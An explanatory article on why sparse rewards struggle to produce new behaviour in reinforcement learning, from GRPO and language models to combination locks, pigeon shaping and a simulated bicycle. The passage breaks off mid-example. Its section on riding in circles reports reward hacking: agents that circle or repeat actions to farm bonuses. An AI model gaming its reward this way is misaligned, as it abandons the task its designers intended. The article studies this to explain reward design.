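# Why reward alone struggles to produce new behaviour, and what has been tried

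## Why a reward cannot strengthen what a learner never does

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a system by trial and reward. The learner tries something, a number scores the result, and a training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely next time. Animal trainers used the principle long before computer scientists turned it into algorithms, and AI companies now use it to improve language models at mathematics and programming. It has a weak point at the very start. Reward acts on behaviour that has already happened. A learner that never produces the wanted behaviour never earns the reward for it, so the training procedure has nothing to make more likely. Researchers call this the bootstrapping problem, and they have looked for ways round it with pigeons, simulated robots, game-playing programs and language models. (The word "bootstrapping" also has an unrelated technical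 meaning in the field, the updating of one estimate of future reward from another.)

For example, a language model has to solve arithmetic problems of ten steps each. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. Here the policy is the neural network, and an action is the next step the model writes. An episode, also called a rollout or a sample for language models, is one complete attempt, from the question to the final answer. A program compares the final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This reward is sparse because it comes only on success, so nine correct steps followed by a mistake earn the same 0 as ten lines of nonsense. This kind of training is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

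### How the update works

Most reward training of language models uses some form of policy gradient. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, write the direction in which training moves the network's parameters as

∇J = E[ A · ∇ log π(a | q) ]

Here π(a | q) is the probability the policy gives to attempt a at question q, and ∇ log π(a | q) is the change in the parameters that would make that attempt more likely. A is the advantage, which measures how much better the attempt scored than a baseline. E is an average over attempts the policy produces. In practice the model makes a batch of attempts, the checker scores them, and the algorithm turns each score into an advantage. It then shifts the parameters so that every step of an above-average attempt becomes more likely and every step of a below-average attempt less likely. Attempts the policy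 did not make do not enter the formula.

The method is crude even when it works. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, described the problem in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. If three attempts in a hundred reach the right answer, training makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in those three more likely, including the tokens in any wrong turns the model took on the way.

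A common algorithm of this type is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question it samples a group of attempts and gives attempt i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If all the attempts fail, every reward is 0, and so is the mean. The numerator for each attempt and the spread are then both 0, which leaves 0/0. Standard implementations set the advantage to zero in this case, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes. The variant in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) leaves out the division, so it gives zero without needing that convention. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward-driven part of the update then vanishes whatever the network's parameters are. A KL penalty, an optional term that pulls the policy back towards its starting version, can remain.

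*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports training on 190 competition mathematics problems that a small model had either always solved or never solved in 512 attempts. The advantage signal disappeared and the KL penalty dominated the updates. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of attempts, so problems that the model always solves are as useless as those it always fails. Some systems, such as *DAPO* (2025), therefore discard both kinds and keep sampling until the batch contains only groups with both correct and incorrect answers. This avoids wasted updates but does not help with problems that the model cannot solve. *EP-GRPO* (2026) points out that all-wrong groups are most common early in training and on hard tasks.

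Even if the algorithm scored each failure as −1 and subtracted no baseline, the learner would get little information about the right answer from failing. A failed batch would lower the probability of whatever the model had tried, but the lost probability would spread over all the alternatives, only one of which is right. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's essay *Bits per sample*, Patel gives the example of an untrained model that has to complete "The sky is". Ordinary training on text shows it the word "blue" at once, while reward training only marks one guess after another as wrong, from a vocabulary of something like 100,000 tokens.

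### Ten steps at even odds

If the model gets each step of the ten-step problems right half the time, independently of the others, a whole attempt succeeds with probability (1/2)^10, or one in 1,024. With groups of eight, the chance that a group contains at least one success is 1 − (1023/1024)^8, or about one in 128. The model learns nothing from the other 127 groups. When a group contains one success, that attempt receives a large advantage, about 2.65, and each of the seven failures receives about −0.38.

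A larger batch removes the noise from the updates, but the average update is still very small. Consider a policy with one adjustable number, a logit z, and a probability of success p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The expected reward is p, and its slope with respect to z is p(1 − p). At p = 1/2 the slope is 0.25. At p = 1/1,024 it is about 0.00098, roughly 256 times smaller. These slopes are the exact gradients that an infinite number of attempts would give.

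The slope also determines how long the learner takes to escape. Each update moves z by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), and a given movement of z changes p by a further factor of p(1 − p). While p is small, it therefore grows at a rate proportional to p², and the time it takes to become large is roughly proportional to 1/p. Under this equation, with time measured in units set by the learning rate, p takes about 13 units to climb from 1/10 to 1/2, and about 1,037 units to climb from 1/1,024 to 1/2. Giving each of the ten steps its own logit changes the constants but not the 1/p pattern.

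GRPO's division by the spread helps somewhat, because it enlarges weak signals. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives GRPO's average behaviour with a perfect checker and finds that p grows at a rate proportional to p to the power 3/2, so the escape time rises only as 1/√p. This holds only when groups are large enough to measure the spread. With groups of eight and p at one in 1,024, nearly every group has a spread of zero, and the escape time again rises as 1/p. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a method that gives harder problems more weight kept a larger share of training problems productive than GRPO did, though a problem with no correct attempt still contributed no gradient.

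Theoretical results for more realistic networks are similar. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on tasks made of many chained steps. When a task exceeds a critical length and only the final outcome is rewarded, the gradient at the start of training shrinks exponentially with the number of steps.

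The length of a task slows learning when it lowers the chance of success. In *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) solved a small model in which an agent chooses velocities and earns most of its reward for ending close to a target. Learning time grew exponentially with the squared distance between the target and the place where the untrained agent usually ended up, because the chance of a hit fell with that distance. Learning time did not grow with the number of time steps if the spread of starting endpoints stayed the same. In the arithmetic example, the number of steps matters because each step halves the chance of success.

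### How much one episode can teach

There is another way to reach the same conclusion, by counting information. A pass-or-fail reward has two possible values, so it can carry at most one bit. It carries the full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. At other success rates the average is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which comes to about 0.011 bits when p is 0.001. Nearly every episode ends in the failure that anyone would have predicted. Patel sets this beside learning from a correct example, which supplies −log₂ p bits. For the ten-step problem that is ten bits, one for each two-way choice, or about 900 times what the average pass-or-fail result supplies.

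Toby Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), also takes into account the length of the episode. Reasoning models at the time wrote perhaps 10,000 tokens before the checker returned its single bit, or at most 0.0001 bits per token. Ord estimates that pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text, supplies about 3 bits per token for most of that stage. For tasks that take a million tokens, the gap is around a millionfold. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw". At 10,000 tokens an attempt, one success on the ten-step problem takes about ten million tokens.

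These figures are upper limits, and they treat all bits as equally valuable. Ord concedes both points and adds that graded rewards for partial success could raise the limit. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency (2026)* develops the second point. Reward training often produces large gains within a few hundred updates, sometimes within ten, which would be odd if only the quantity of information mattered. The post explains that most of what pre-training teaches has little to do with the task, whereas the reward bears directly on it. That seems a fair reply to the claim that reward training is inefficient in general, but it does not address tasks where the model rarely succeeds. The post accepts that pre-training, or further training on suitable examples, must first bring the model to a reasonable rate of success.

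### The argument, and where it gives way

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. A policy-gradient update learns only from attempts that the policy has made, each weighted by how its reward compares with a baseline.
2. If the policy never produces a behaviour, no attempt carries the reward for that behaviour.
3. If all attempts earn the same reward, the reward-driven update is zero.
4. So a reward for a behaviour cannot begin to strengthen it until something else has caused the learner to produce it.

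The reasoning is sound, but the "never" in its second premise seldom holds exactly for real networks. In the equations of Rad and colleagues, a success probability of exactly zero stays at zero however long training continues. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that the last layer of a language model gives every token, and hence every finite answer, some positive probability. Exact zeros arise when the sampling procedure cuts off unlikely tokens or when the rules forbid an action. In other cases the limit is practical, because a behaviour with probability far below 1/n will rarely appear in n attempts. The useful notion is therefore effective reach, the set of behaviours that a policy produces often enough to appear within a feasible number of attempts.

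The number of attempts needed can still be impractical. If a task takes twenty steps and each has even odds of going right, about one attempt in a million succeeds, and a large laboratory could run that many for a problem it cared about. With a hundred steps, about one attempt in 10^30 succeeds, and nobody will ever run that many. Formal work on exploration gives precise bounds of this kind for blind search.

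*SAGE* (2026) defends a stronger version of this claim. It states a theorem that standard RLVR with a KL penalty cannot give a non-negligible probability to a correct answer unless the starting model already did. A limit of this kind can arise because, with the penalty in place, the best possible policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a fixed factor, which depends on the strength of the penalty. If the factor is 100, odds of 1 to 1,023 become about 1 to 10, while odds of one to a billion only become one to ten million. How much the theorem rules out depends on what counts as "negligible" and on whether the training uses the penalty at all.

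A neural network uses the same parameters to produce all its answers, so rewarding one behaviour changes the probability of others. The argument also leaves this out. Suppose the training set also contains five-step problems of the same kind. The model solves these once in 32 attempts on average, so more than one in five groups of eight attempts contains a success. If training on them raises the reliability of each step from 50% to 90%, the model will solve the ten-step problems about 35% of the time, although it has never earned a reward on one.

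There is some evidence that this happens on real problems. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) tracks 3,795 problems on which a model failed in all of its first eight attempts. By the end of training, the model had solved about 65% of them at least once. This figure overstates the method's effect because it counts successes across all of training, and later attempts would have produced some successes anyway. Eight failures are also weak evidence that a model cannot solve a problem, since a model that succeeds 1% of the time would fail all eight attempts more than 90% of the time. The result shows that a model can later solve problems it failed at first, but not how much of that recovery came from generalisation.

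Spillover can also do harm. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that when correct answers are unlikely at the start, training tends to strengthen the model's most confident answers, even if they are wrong. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves a version of this in a constructed case. The model can pick the right sub-task, which always leads to reward, or a wrong one, which leads to reward half the time by luck. If the starting model picks the right one too rarely, training converges on the wrong one.

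### Four meanings of "new"

Disputes about whether reward can create new behaviour often turn on the word "new", which has at least four meanings.

A behaviour may be new to the world, meaning that nobody has done it before. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay gives the example of Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. This kind of novelty has little bearing on the bootstrapping problem, because a learner that easily stumbles on something no human has thought of may still never stumble on something every child can do.

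When people say that reward has taught a model something new, they often mean that it has made a rare behaviour reliable. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, Wu and colleagues found that the base model (the model before this reward training) solved 12% in one attempt and the trained model 96%. Given 2,048 attempts at each puzzle, both models solved them all. Reward is good at making rare behaviour reliable, which is consistent with the argument above.

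A harder case is behaviour that the base model could not feasibly produce. In the same study, one trained model solved 48 questions that its base model had never answered correctly in a thousand or more attempts. It also failed on 175 that the base model could solve. Researchers disagree about what such counts of repeated attempts show, but the 48 questions may be examples of this.

Finally, a behaviour may be a new combination of old parts. In the ten-step problem, the model can do every step but almost never does all ten in a row. Contributors to a LessWrong forum discussion, *Tsinghua paper does RL really incentivize reasoning capacity*, argued over a twenty-step version. Some held that a model which succeeds once in a million attempts cannot do the task in any useful sense, so training it to succeed reliably gives it a new ability. Others thought this stretched the word "ability". One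 of them noted that a network trained as a calculator gives some tiny probability to answering "duck" when asked for two plus two, and nobody would say it has learned to do that. Both points seem right. A tiny probability of success is poor evidence that the model already had the ability, so it is also poor evidence that training added nothing.

### Where the name comes from

The term comes from evolutionary robotics, where researchers breed robot controllers instead of programming them. The review *Evolutionary robotics* describes a process that usually starts from a random first generation. The experimenter measures each candidate's fitness, and the fitter ones produce the next generation. If the task is so hard that the whole first generation scores zero, selection has no fitter candidates to choose and evolution cannot start. GRPO closely resembles this process. Rad and colleagues show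 that its average behaviour follows the same form of equation biologists use for natural selection, in which types with above-average fitness spread and the rest decline.

Roboticists had several remedies well before language models existed, and most later remedies are related to them. Delarboulas, Schoenauer and Sebag (2010), in *Open-Ended Evolutionary Robotics*, illustrate the "bootstrap problem" with mazes in which a robot has to reach the farthest chamber. Rewarding it for reducing its straight-line distance to the goal traps it in dead ends. As remedies, they list staged goals (learning to walk before learning to run), pressure for diversity, placing competent individuals in the first population, and evolving competing populations side by side. They themselves propose rewarding robots for the variety of what they sense.

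Each remedy has to get the first success from somewhere other than the reward for it. The useful questions about any learner that got past the problem are therefore where its first success came from, what it took to get it, and what happens when that source is removed. Andrey Kurenkov, in his 2018 Gradient essay *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw*, doubted that anyone should want to do without such a source. He argued that a person who played an unfamiliar board game without learning its aim might lose for weeks before winning once, and that nobody would choose to learn that way.

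Karpathy's early work at OpenAI is a simple example. He tried to train agents to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse, but random typing and clicking almost never earned a reward, and he told Patel that the agents never made progress. Developers now train computer-using agents on top of language models. The first successes come from what the model learned from human text, but the model has to be pre-trained first. The early web agents show roughly what happens without pre-training, though much else in the field has changed since then.

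## A combination lock: what blind search costs

The combination lock is a much simpler setting in which theorists study the kind of failure that stopped Karpathy's web agents. A lock might have 20 positions in a row, with two possible actions at each. One action moves the learner on to the next position, and the other sends it back to the start. The only reward comes from the correct action at the twentieth position, which opens the lock. *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* calls this design a "keylock" and uses it to show why simple greedy strategies fail.

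An episode lasts until the learner makes a mistake or opens the lock. A learner that acts at random succeeds with probability (1/2)^20, or once in 1,048,576 episodes. Most of those episodes end after a step or two, so the total is about 2.1 million actions. More generally, with A actions at each of H positions, a random learner needs on the order of A^H episodes to get a single reward, according to Jamieson's lecture slides for a University of Washington course.

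Now suppose the learner can see its position and remember what happened there. It repeats any action that has already moved it forward, and where it does not yet know the right action, it tries one it has not tried. Each position has only two actions, so if one fails, the other must be correct. The learner therefore fails at most 20 times, and about ten times on average, before it opens the lock and earns its first reward. In the worst case it needs 230 actions: 1 + 2 + … + 20 for the failed episodes, and 20 more for the one that opens the lock.

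### Hiding the position

In a harder version, the learner chooses 20 actions and then finds out only whether the lock opened. Every episode must run for all 20 actions, because stopping at the first mistake would reveal where it was.

No strategy does much better than guessing here. Every attempt has the same result until the lock opens, so the results cannot guide the learner's next choice. A strategy without random choices therefore amounts to a list of sequences that the learner could have written down beforehand. If the locksmith picked the combination at random, each of the 1,048,576 sequences is equally likely, and the chance of having opened the lock after k attempts is at most k/1,048,576. A strategy that makes random choices is a mixture of such lists, so the same limit applies. Avoiding repeats lowers the average from 1,048,576 attempts to about 524,000, while seeing the position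 lowers it to 11.

If the learner can see the position at which it failed, the failure halves the number of remaining combinations, whereas it rules out only one if the position is hidden. Directed exploration, in which the learner chooses actions for what they might reveal, works only if the learner can observe partial progress. A record of its own actions is not enough, since the learner has that even when the position is hidden, just as a model working on the ten-step arithmetic problems has every line it wrote.

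### What theorists have proved

Kakade's doctoral thesis, *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (2003), gives the formal results on both sides. One example is a corridor where two of the three available actions lead away from the goal. The time a random learner needs to reach the end grows exponentially with the corridor's length. At 20 steps, only one action sequence in about 3.5 billion goes straight there.

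Policy-gradient methods explore this way, so their gradient estimate stays at zero until the learner reaches the goal. Kakade points out that this estimate is quite accurate in size, because the true gradient is tiny, but it gives no direction in which to improve. A small gradient therefore does not mean that the policy is close to a good one. Reusing attempts from a more successful policy does not solve the problem either, because the algorithm has to reweight them to correct for the difference between the two policies, and in problems like this the weights become exponentially large.

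These lower bounds apply to undirected exploration, and a small change can be enough to avoid them. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that a learner with no prior knowledge can find a goal in less than exponential time if we penalise it for every action or change the initial values of its estimates. Earlier researchers had concluded that this required extra machinery in the learning method. Suppose each action earns a reward of −1 and all estimates begin at zero. An action the learner has tried without success then looks worse than one it has not tried, so even a greedy learner moves on to something new.

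Researchers call this principle optimism under uncertainty: the learner treats whatever it does not know as promising. Two algorithms turn it into general guarantees. Kearns and Singh published E3, short for "Explicit Explore or Exploit", in 1998, and Brafman and Tennenholtz followed with R-max in 2001. Kakade analyses a slightly modified R-max, which works as follows:

1. The learner counts how often it has tried each action in each state. A state becomes "known" once it has tried every action there m times.
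2. From these trials it estimates where each action leads, and so builds a model of the known part of the world.
3. In the model, every unknown state pays the maximum reward for ever.
4. The learner computes the best plan for the next T steps in this model and follows it. If it lands in an unknown state, it takes the action it has tried least often there.

E3 decides at each stage whether to explore or to collect reward. R-max needs no such decision, and a short argument shows why. Scale the rewards so that the value of any T-step plan lies between 0 and 1. For a plan π, let V(π) be its value in the real world, V_K(π) its value in the optimistic model, and P(π) the probability that it leaves the known states within T steps. The model never underrates a plan, so V_K(π) is at least V(π). It can overrate a plan only through the unknown states, so V(π) is at least V_K(π) − P(π). If π′ is the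 plan that looks best in the model and π* is the one that really is best, then

V(π′) ≥ V_K(π′) − P(π′) ≥ V_K(π*) − P(π′) ≥ V(π*) − P(π′)

The plan is therefore either close to the best possible or has a good chance of reaching an unknown state. With N states and A actions, the second outcome can happen at most N × A × m times before the learner knows everything. (The argument takes the model of the known states as exact. Choosing m large enough keeps the error small.)

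When actions have fixed results, one trial of each is enough, and Kakade proves that the learner acts suboptimally for at most N × A × T steps. For the 20-position lock, the bound is 800 steps, and the learner wasted 210 in the worst case above. In general, no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor, which Kakade proves using a chain just like the lock. When results are partly random, the bound grows as N² × A, with further factors that are polynomial in the length of the plan and the accuracy required. The best lower bound in the thesis grows only as N × A. The gap between these two bounds comes from the question of whether the learner needs an accurate model of where every action leads.

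### Why the guarantees do not carry over to large networks

All of this assumes that the learner can tell exactly which state it is in and recognise that state when it returns, that there are few enough states for it to try everything, and that it can compute the best plan in its model. The lock with visible positions meets these conditions. The hidden version meets them on paper if each possible history of actions counts as a separate state, but then there are more than two million states and the guarantee is useless. Kakade notes that other planning methods remove the dependence on the number of states, but the work they require grows as A^T, which for the lock is again about a million. Without further assumptions, the work must grow with either the number of states or A^T.

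Realistic problems usually have far too many states to count. A camera image or a page of text hardly ever recurs exactly, so a learner that counted visits would find nearly everything new. A neural network avoids this by generalising from one situation to others, but that also undermines the guarantee, because training on the situations a learner has visited shifts the network's estimates for those it has not, and the optimism can wear off before the learner reaches them. Kakade describes another danger of approximation for methods that plan from estimated values. A greedy policy may head for exactly the states where the estimates are most wrong, in which case optimism leads the learner to errors instead of discoveries.

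Kakade's own solution is less general. The learner starts its attempts from a chosen spread of situations, ideally those that a good policy would often visit. The amount of experience needed then no longer depends on the number of states and is polynomial in the length of the task, but someone has to know roughly which situations good behaviour leads to. Other researchers have replaced exact counts with approximate ones, notably for video games.

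Researchers still use the idea of searching outwards from known ground. In *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Sotirchos, Ajanović and Kober (2026) still describe exploration with sparse rewards as a "fundamental challenge". Their agent keeps a list of places at the edge of the area it has explored, goes to one of them, and then heads for the main goal. It did better than the leading alternatives they tested, but it too relies on counting visits, and they showed its advantage in discrete environments.

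### Counting a failure as a success at something else

In a bit-flipping task, the learner sees a random string of n zeros and ones and a random target string, and each action flips one bit. It receives −1 at every step until the strings match, and it has n steps. A person would compare the two strings and flip the bits that differ, but a reward-driven learner first has to hit the target by accident, and with 50 bits there are about 10^15 strings. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) observes that bonuses for novelty do not help here, because the learner already visits plenty of different strings and there are too many to get through.

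The method changes the goal after the episode. Suppose the learner starts at 0000, aims for 1111 and ends up at 0110. It has failed, but the same actions would have succeeded if the target had been 0110. The algorithm therefore stores the episode twice, once with the original target and once with the string the learner reached, and recalculates the rewards for the second copy. The network takes the goal as an input, so what it learns about reaching 0110 can carry over to other targets. Every relabelled episode contains a success, and its last few steps are easy examples of reaching a string one or two flips away.

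Andrychowicz and colleagues tested this with DQN, an algorithm that trains a network to estimate the future reward of each action. DQN alone solved the task only up to 13 bits (8,192 possible strings), but with relabelling it solved the task up to 50 bits.

They then moved to a simulated robot arm that had to push a box, slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, or lift a box to a point in the air. A standard algorithm for continuous movements solved none of the three tasks, and adding a count-based bonus brought some progress only on sliding. With relabelling, the arm learned all three almost perfectly. Relabelling also helped when only one goal mattered, although the arm learned faster when it trained on many. Lifting needed another source of first successes. At first, the researchers could train it only by starting half the episodes from a recorded state in which the gripper already held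 the box. They later found that putting some of the targets on the table was enough.

Relabelling needs almost no extra attempts, but it requires a reward that a program can recalculate for any goal and an easy way to tell which goal a state satisfies. The learner must also be able to use the outcomes it reaches by accident to learn something about the ones it is trying to reach. An attempt on a visible lock that gets as far as position 7 can count as a success at reaching position 7. But every failed attempt on a hidden lock simply leaves it closed, so the learner would only learn from relabelling how to keep the lock closed.

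Vazaios (2025), in *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning*, added relabelling to AlphaZero, a program that combines a network with look-ahead search, and tested it on tasks including 50-bit strings. The agent struggled to learn with too few relabelled examples, and with too many it forgot earlier experience and became unstable. *Hindsight Expectation Maximization for Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that relabelling still performed well at 50 bits, but did drastically worse in a continuous navigation task as the number of dimensions grew.

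### How learning can turn a spike into a slope

Evolution can also face a combination-lock problem. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) describes an organism whose brain has 20 possible connections and which gains an advantage only if all 20 are set correctly, so 19 correct settings are worth no more than none. In the simulation, each connection has a gene with three possible forms: 1 (connection present, the correct setting), 0 (absent) or ? (left to learning). On each learning trial, the organism sets its undecided connections at random. If it finds the right combination, it stops searching and keeps those settings.

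*Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024), a commentary on the simulation, describes a population of 1,000 organisms with 1,000 learning trials each. The earlier an organism found the right combination, the more likely it was to become a parent. At the start, half the genes were ?, a quarter were 1 and a quarter were 0.

Learning of this kind does not reduce the number of trials needed for the first success. At the start, a connection is right a quarter of the time because of its gene and another quarter through a lucky switch setting, so each trial has the same one-in-1,048,576 chance as a blind guess at the lock. But the first generation makes up to a million trials, and the chance that at least one organism succeeds is about 43%. Without learning, a generation of 1,000 organisms gets only 1,000 guesses. Hinton and Nowlan's argument depends on a learning trial taking far less time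 and energy than producing a new organism.

Learning also makes partial answers useful. An organism with no wrong genes and ten undecided ones needs about 1,024 trials on average. With nine undecided genes it needs 512, and with five it needs 32. Each additional correct gene halves the search, so organisms closer to the answer tend to find it sooner and leave more offspring. A single wrong gene makes success impossible. In Houghton's account, the wrong genes had disappeared by about generation 20, after roughly 20,000 organisms. About 45% of the genes were still undecided, and that share did not appear to change afterwards. Hinton and Nowlan explain that there is little pressure to fix the last few genes because learning fills them in so quickly.

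Without learning, evolution never solved the problem. Even if an organism had found the combination, mating with almost any other organism would have broken it up. A good organism would have, on average, fewer than one equally good child without learning and more than one with it.

Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge that learning can help only if the organism can recognise the right combination when it finds it. The learner on the hidden lock can do this too, since it can tell when the lock opens. Evolution gains from having many attempts within each lifetime and a reward that depends on how soon one of them works. How much this matters in nature is uncertain. Hinton and Nowlan chose an extreme case, and they concede that the effect is of little interest if real evolutionary problems already allow fitness to improve gradually.

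Cooperation, like learning, can lead to partial answers being rewarded. Houghton replaced learning with cooperation by putting 1,024 agents into random groups of four and counting a group as successful if, for each of the 20 genes, at least one member had the right version. Houghton set the starting share of right genes at 30%, so that about one group in the first round would succeed by chance. The average number of right genes per agent then climbed quickly from six to 16, and more slowly towards 20. In runs without cooperation, the population did not find the combination.

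## A pigeon and a simulated bicycle: rewarding progress

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, partial answers became valuable because learning could complete them quickly. Animal trainers make partial answers valuable directly, by rewarding them. The psychologist B. F. Skinner developed this method, called shaping, with pigeons. The 1953 book *Science and Human Behavior* describes how Skinner taught a bird to peck a particular spot in its cage:

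1. Give the bird food when it turns slightly towards the spot, wherever it is in the cage. It begins to turn that way more often.
2. Hold the food back until the bird also moves slightly towards the spot.
3. Reward positions closer and closer to the spot.
4. Then reward the bird only for moving its head slightly forward.
5. Finally, reward it only when its beak touches the spot.

Skinner wrote that the final response has a very low probability at the start, and that "in some cases it may even be zero". This is consistent with the argument that reward cannot strengthen what a learner never does. At every stage, the trainer rewards something the bird already does. The trainer rewards pecking only at the last stage, when the bird is standing at the spot with its head forward and a peck is a small movement away.

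### Why moving the criterion works

An animal never repeats a rewarded movement exactly. Some of a pigeon's turns, for example, go a little further than others, and the trainer can reward only those. As the animal's average behaviour shifts, the variation around it shifts too, so movements that were once extremely rare become common.

Suppose a single number measures how close each movement comes to a peck, and that it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A peck requires a value at least 6 above the bird's starting average, so a trainer who waits for one will see it about once in a billion movements. If the trainer instead rewards any movement at least 1 above that average, about one in six qualifies. Once rewards have raised the average by 1, the trainer can raise the requirement to 2, and about one movement in six will again qualify. The sixth stage requires a peck. If each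 stage takes ten rewards, the bird needs about 380 movements in total.

Rewarding progress works only if the behaviour keeps varying. An animal that has become very consistent at one stage may never meet the next criterion by chance. Withholding food for the usual behaviour helps, because animals often respond with an "extinction burst", in which they try many other things. The trainer can then reward whichever comes closest to the target.

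The trainer must also recognise progress. On the 20-position lock with hidden positions, the best strategy takes about 524,000 attempts on average. Suppose a trainer who knows the combination clicks after every correct action. There are only two actions at each position, so if there is no click, the other action is correct. One attempt reveals the whole combination, and the second opens the lock. The 20 signals carry 20 bits, which is all the information in the combination. The learner saves hundreds of thousands of attempts because the trainer already knew the combination. Skinner needed to know much less, because a trainer can see which of two movements is closer to a peck without knowing how a pigeon controls its neck.

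### What the animal brings

Marian and Keller Breland, two of Skinner's students, tried to shape a pig and a raccoon to put coins in a piggy bank for food. The pig began rooting the coin into the ground instead. The raccoon learned to deposit one coin, but when it had to deposit two, it rubbed them together as if washing food. *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, the Brelands' 1961 paper, describes such failures. The animals treated the coins as they would treat food, although doing so delayed the real food. Shaping can therefore fail even when the trainer knows which steps to reward.

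The same tendency may partly explain Skinner's own example. In 1968 Brown and Jenkins reported that pigeons will start pecking a key if it regularly lights up shortly before food arrives, even though the food comes whatever the bird does. In later experiments, researchers withheld the food whenever the pigeons pecked, and they kept pecking for thousands of trials. Pigeons evidently tend to peck at things that signal food, so the trainer's sequence of rewards may not be the only cause of the first peck.

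### Learning to balance, then to steer

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm of the Niels Bohr Institute applied shaping to a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), they explain that the learner had to work out how to stay upright and how to ride to a particular place at the same time.

The agent could learn to balance without shaping. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes an agent whose only feedback was a punishment for falling over. At each instant it received the bicycle's lean, the speed and acceleration of that lean, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift the rider's weight. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides covered seven metres. On average, agents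 fell about 500 times before they could balance for 1,000 seconds. An untrained agent can learn from the punishment alone because some of its rides last longer than others.

Reaching a distant goal is harder than balancing. A rider that falls within seven metres will never arrive, and even one that has learned to balance has no reason to ride towards the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore added rewards for progress towards it. Martin (2003), in *The Essential Dynamics Algorithm*, reports that their agent took 1,700 episodes to ride stably and 4,200 to reach the goal for the first time. Even then it tended to ride in loops, covering about seven kilometres to reach a goal one kilometre away. Randløv's figure for learning to ride was much lower, at 500, perhaps partly because the agents in that earlier account had no destination.

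These numbers do not measure how much training the shaping saved, and Martin's experiments suggest that the task was easier than it looks. Martin tested very simple policies, in which each action was a randomly weighted sum of a few measurements of the bicycle. About one in 180 of these policies consistently reached the goal, and over half of those took a path within 1% of the length of the best known solutions. Trying such policies at random would therefore have needed a few hundred episodes, far fewer than the shaped learner. Random search works much better here when it varies the whole policy instead of each action, because a random policy steers consistently for the whole ride, whereas separate random actions at each instant mostly cancel out or tip the bicycle over.

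Shaping could still be very effective when combined with other methods. Martin's algorithm learned a model of how the bicycle moves and used a shaping reward for staying upright and facing the goal. It fell 40 to 60 times before it could ride without falling. After one successful ride, it consistently went almost straight to the goal.

### Riding in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm's first attempt at rewarding progress failed. The agent earned a bonus whenever it moved closer to the goal and lost nothing when it moved away. According to their description, quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

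The algorithm had found a good way to earn reward. Suppose the bonus is one point for each metre of progress towards a distant goal, with no penalty for moving away. On a circle of radius r, the rider moves 2r metres closer to the goal on one half of the lap and 2r metres away on the other, so each lap of 2πr metres earns 2r points. After about 3.1 kilometres of circling, the rider has earned as many points as it would for riding one kilometre to the goal, and it can continue indefinitely.

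The same problem appears in other tasks. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and might learn to keep touching it instead of trying to win. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions*, an agent trained on a racing game went round in circles instead of finishing the race.

### A bonus that cancels

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a general repair. The designer first chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state, higher for states that seem closer to success. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the bonus

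F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 by which the learner multiplies a reward for each step it has to wait. Over an attempt that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the designer gives the final state a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. In a task that never ends, the final potential's term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The learner's choices cannot affect where it started, so the bonus changes the value of every policy by the same amount. The best policy is therefore still the best with the bonus added, and any nearly optimal policy is still nearly optimal.

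Suppose A, B and C form a loop. The learner starts at A and can go only to B, and from B only to C. From C it can either return to A or step to the goal, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the attempt. The discount factor is 0.9. A naive designer gives a reward of 3 for each move from A to B or from B to C. A more careful designer uses potentials of 0 for A, 3 for B, 6 for C and 0 for the goal.

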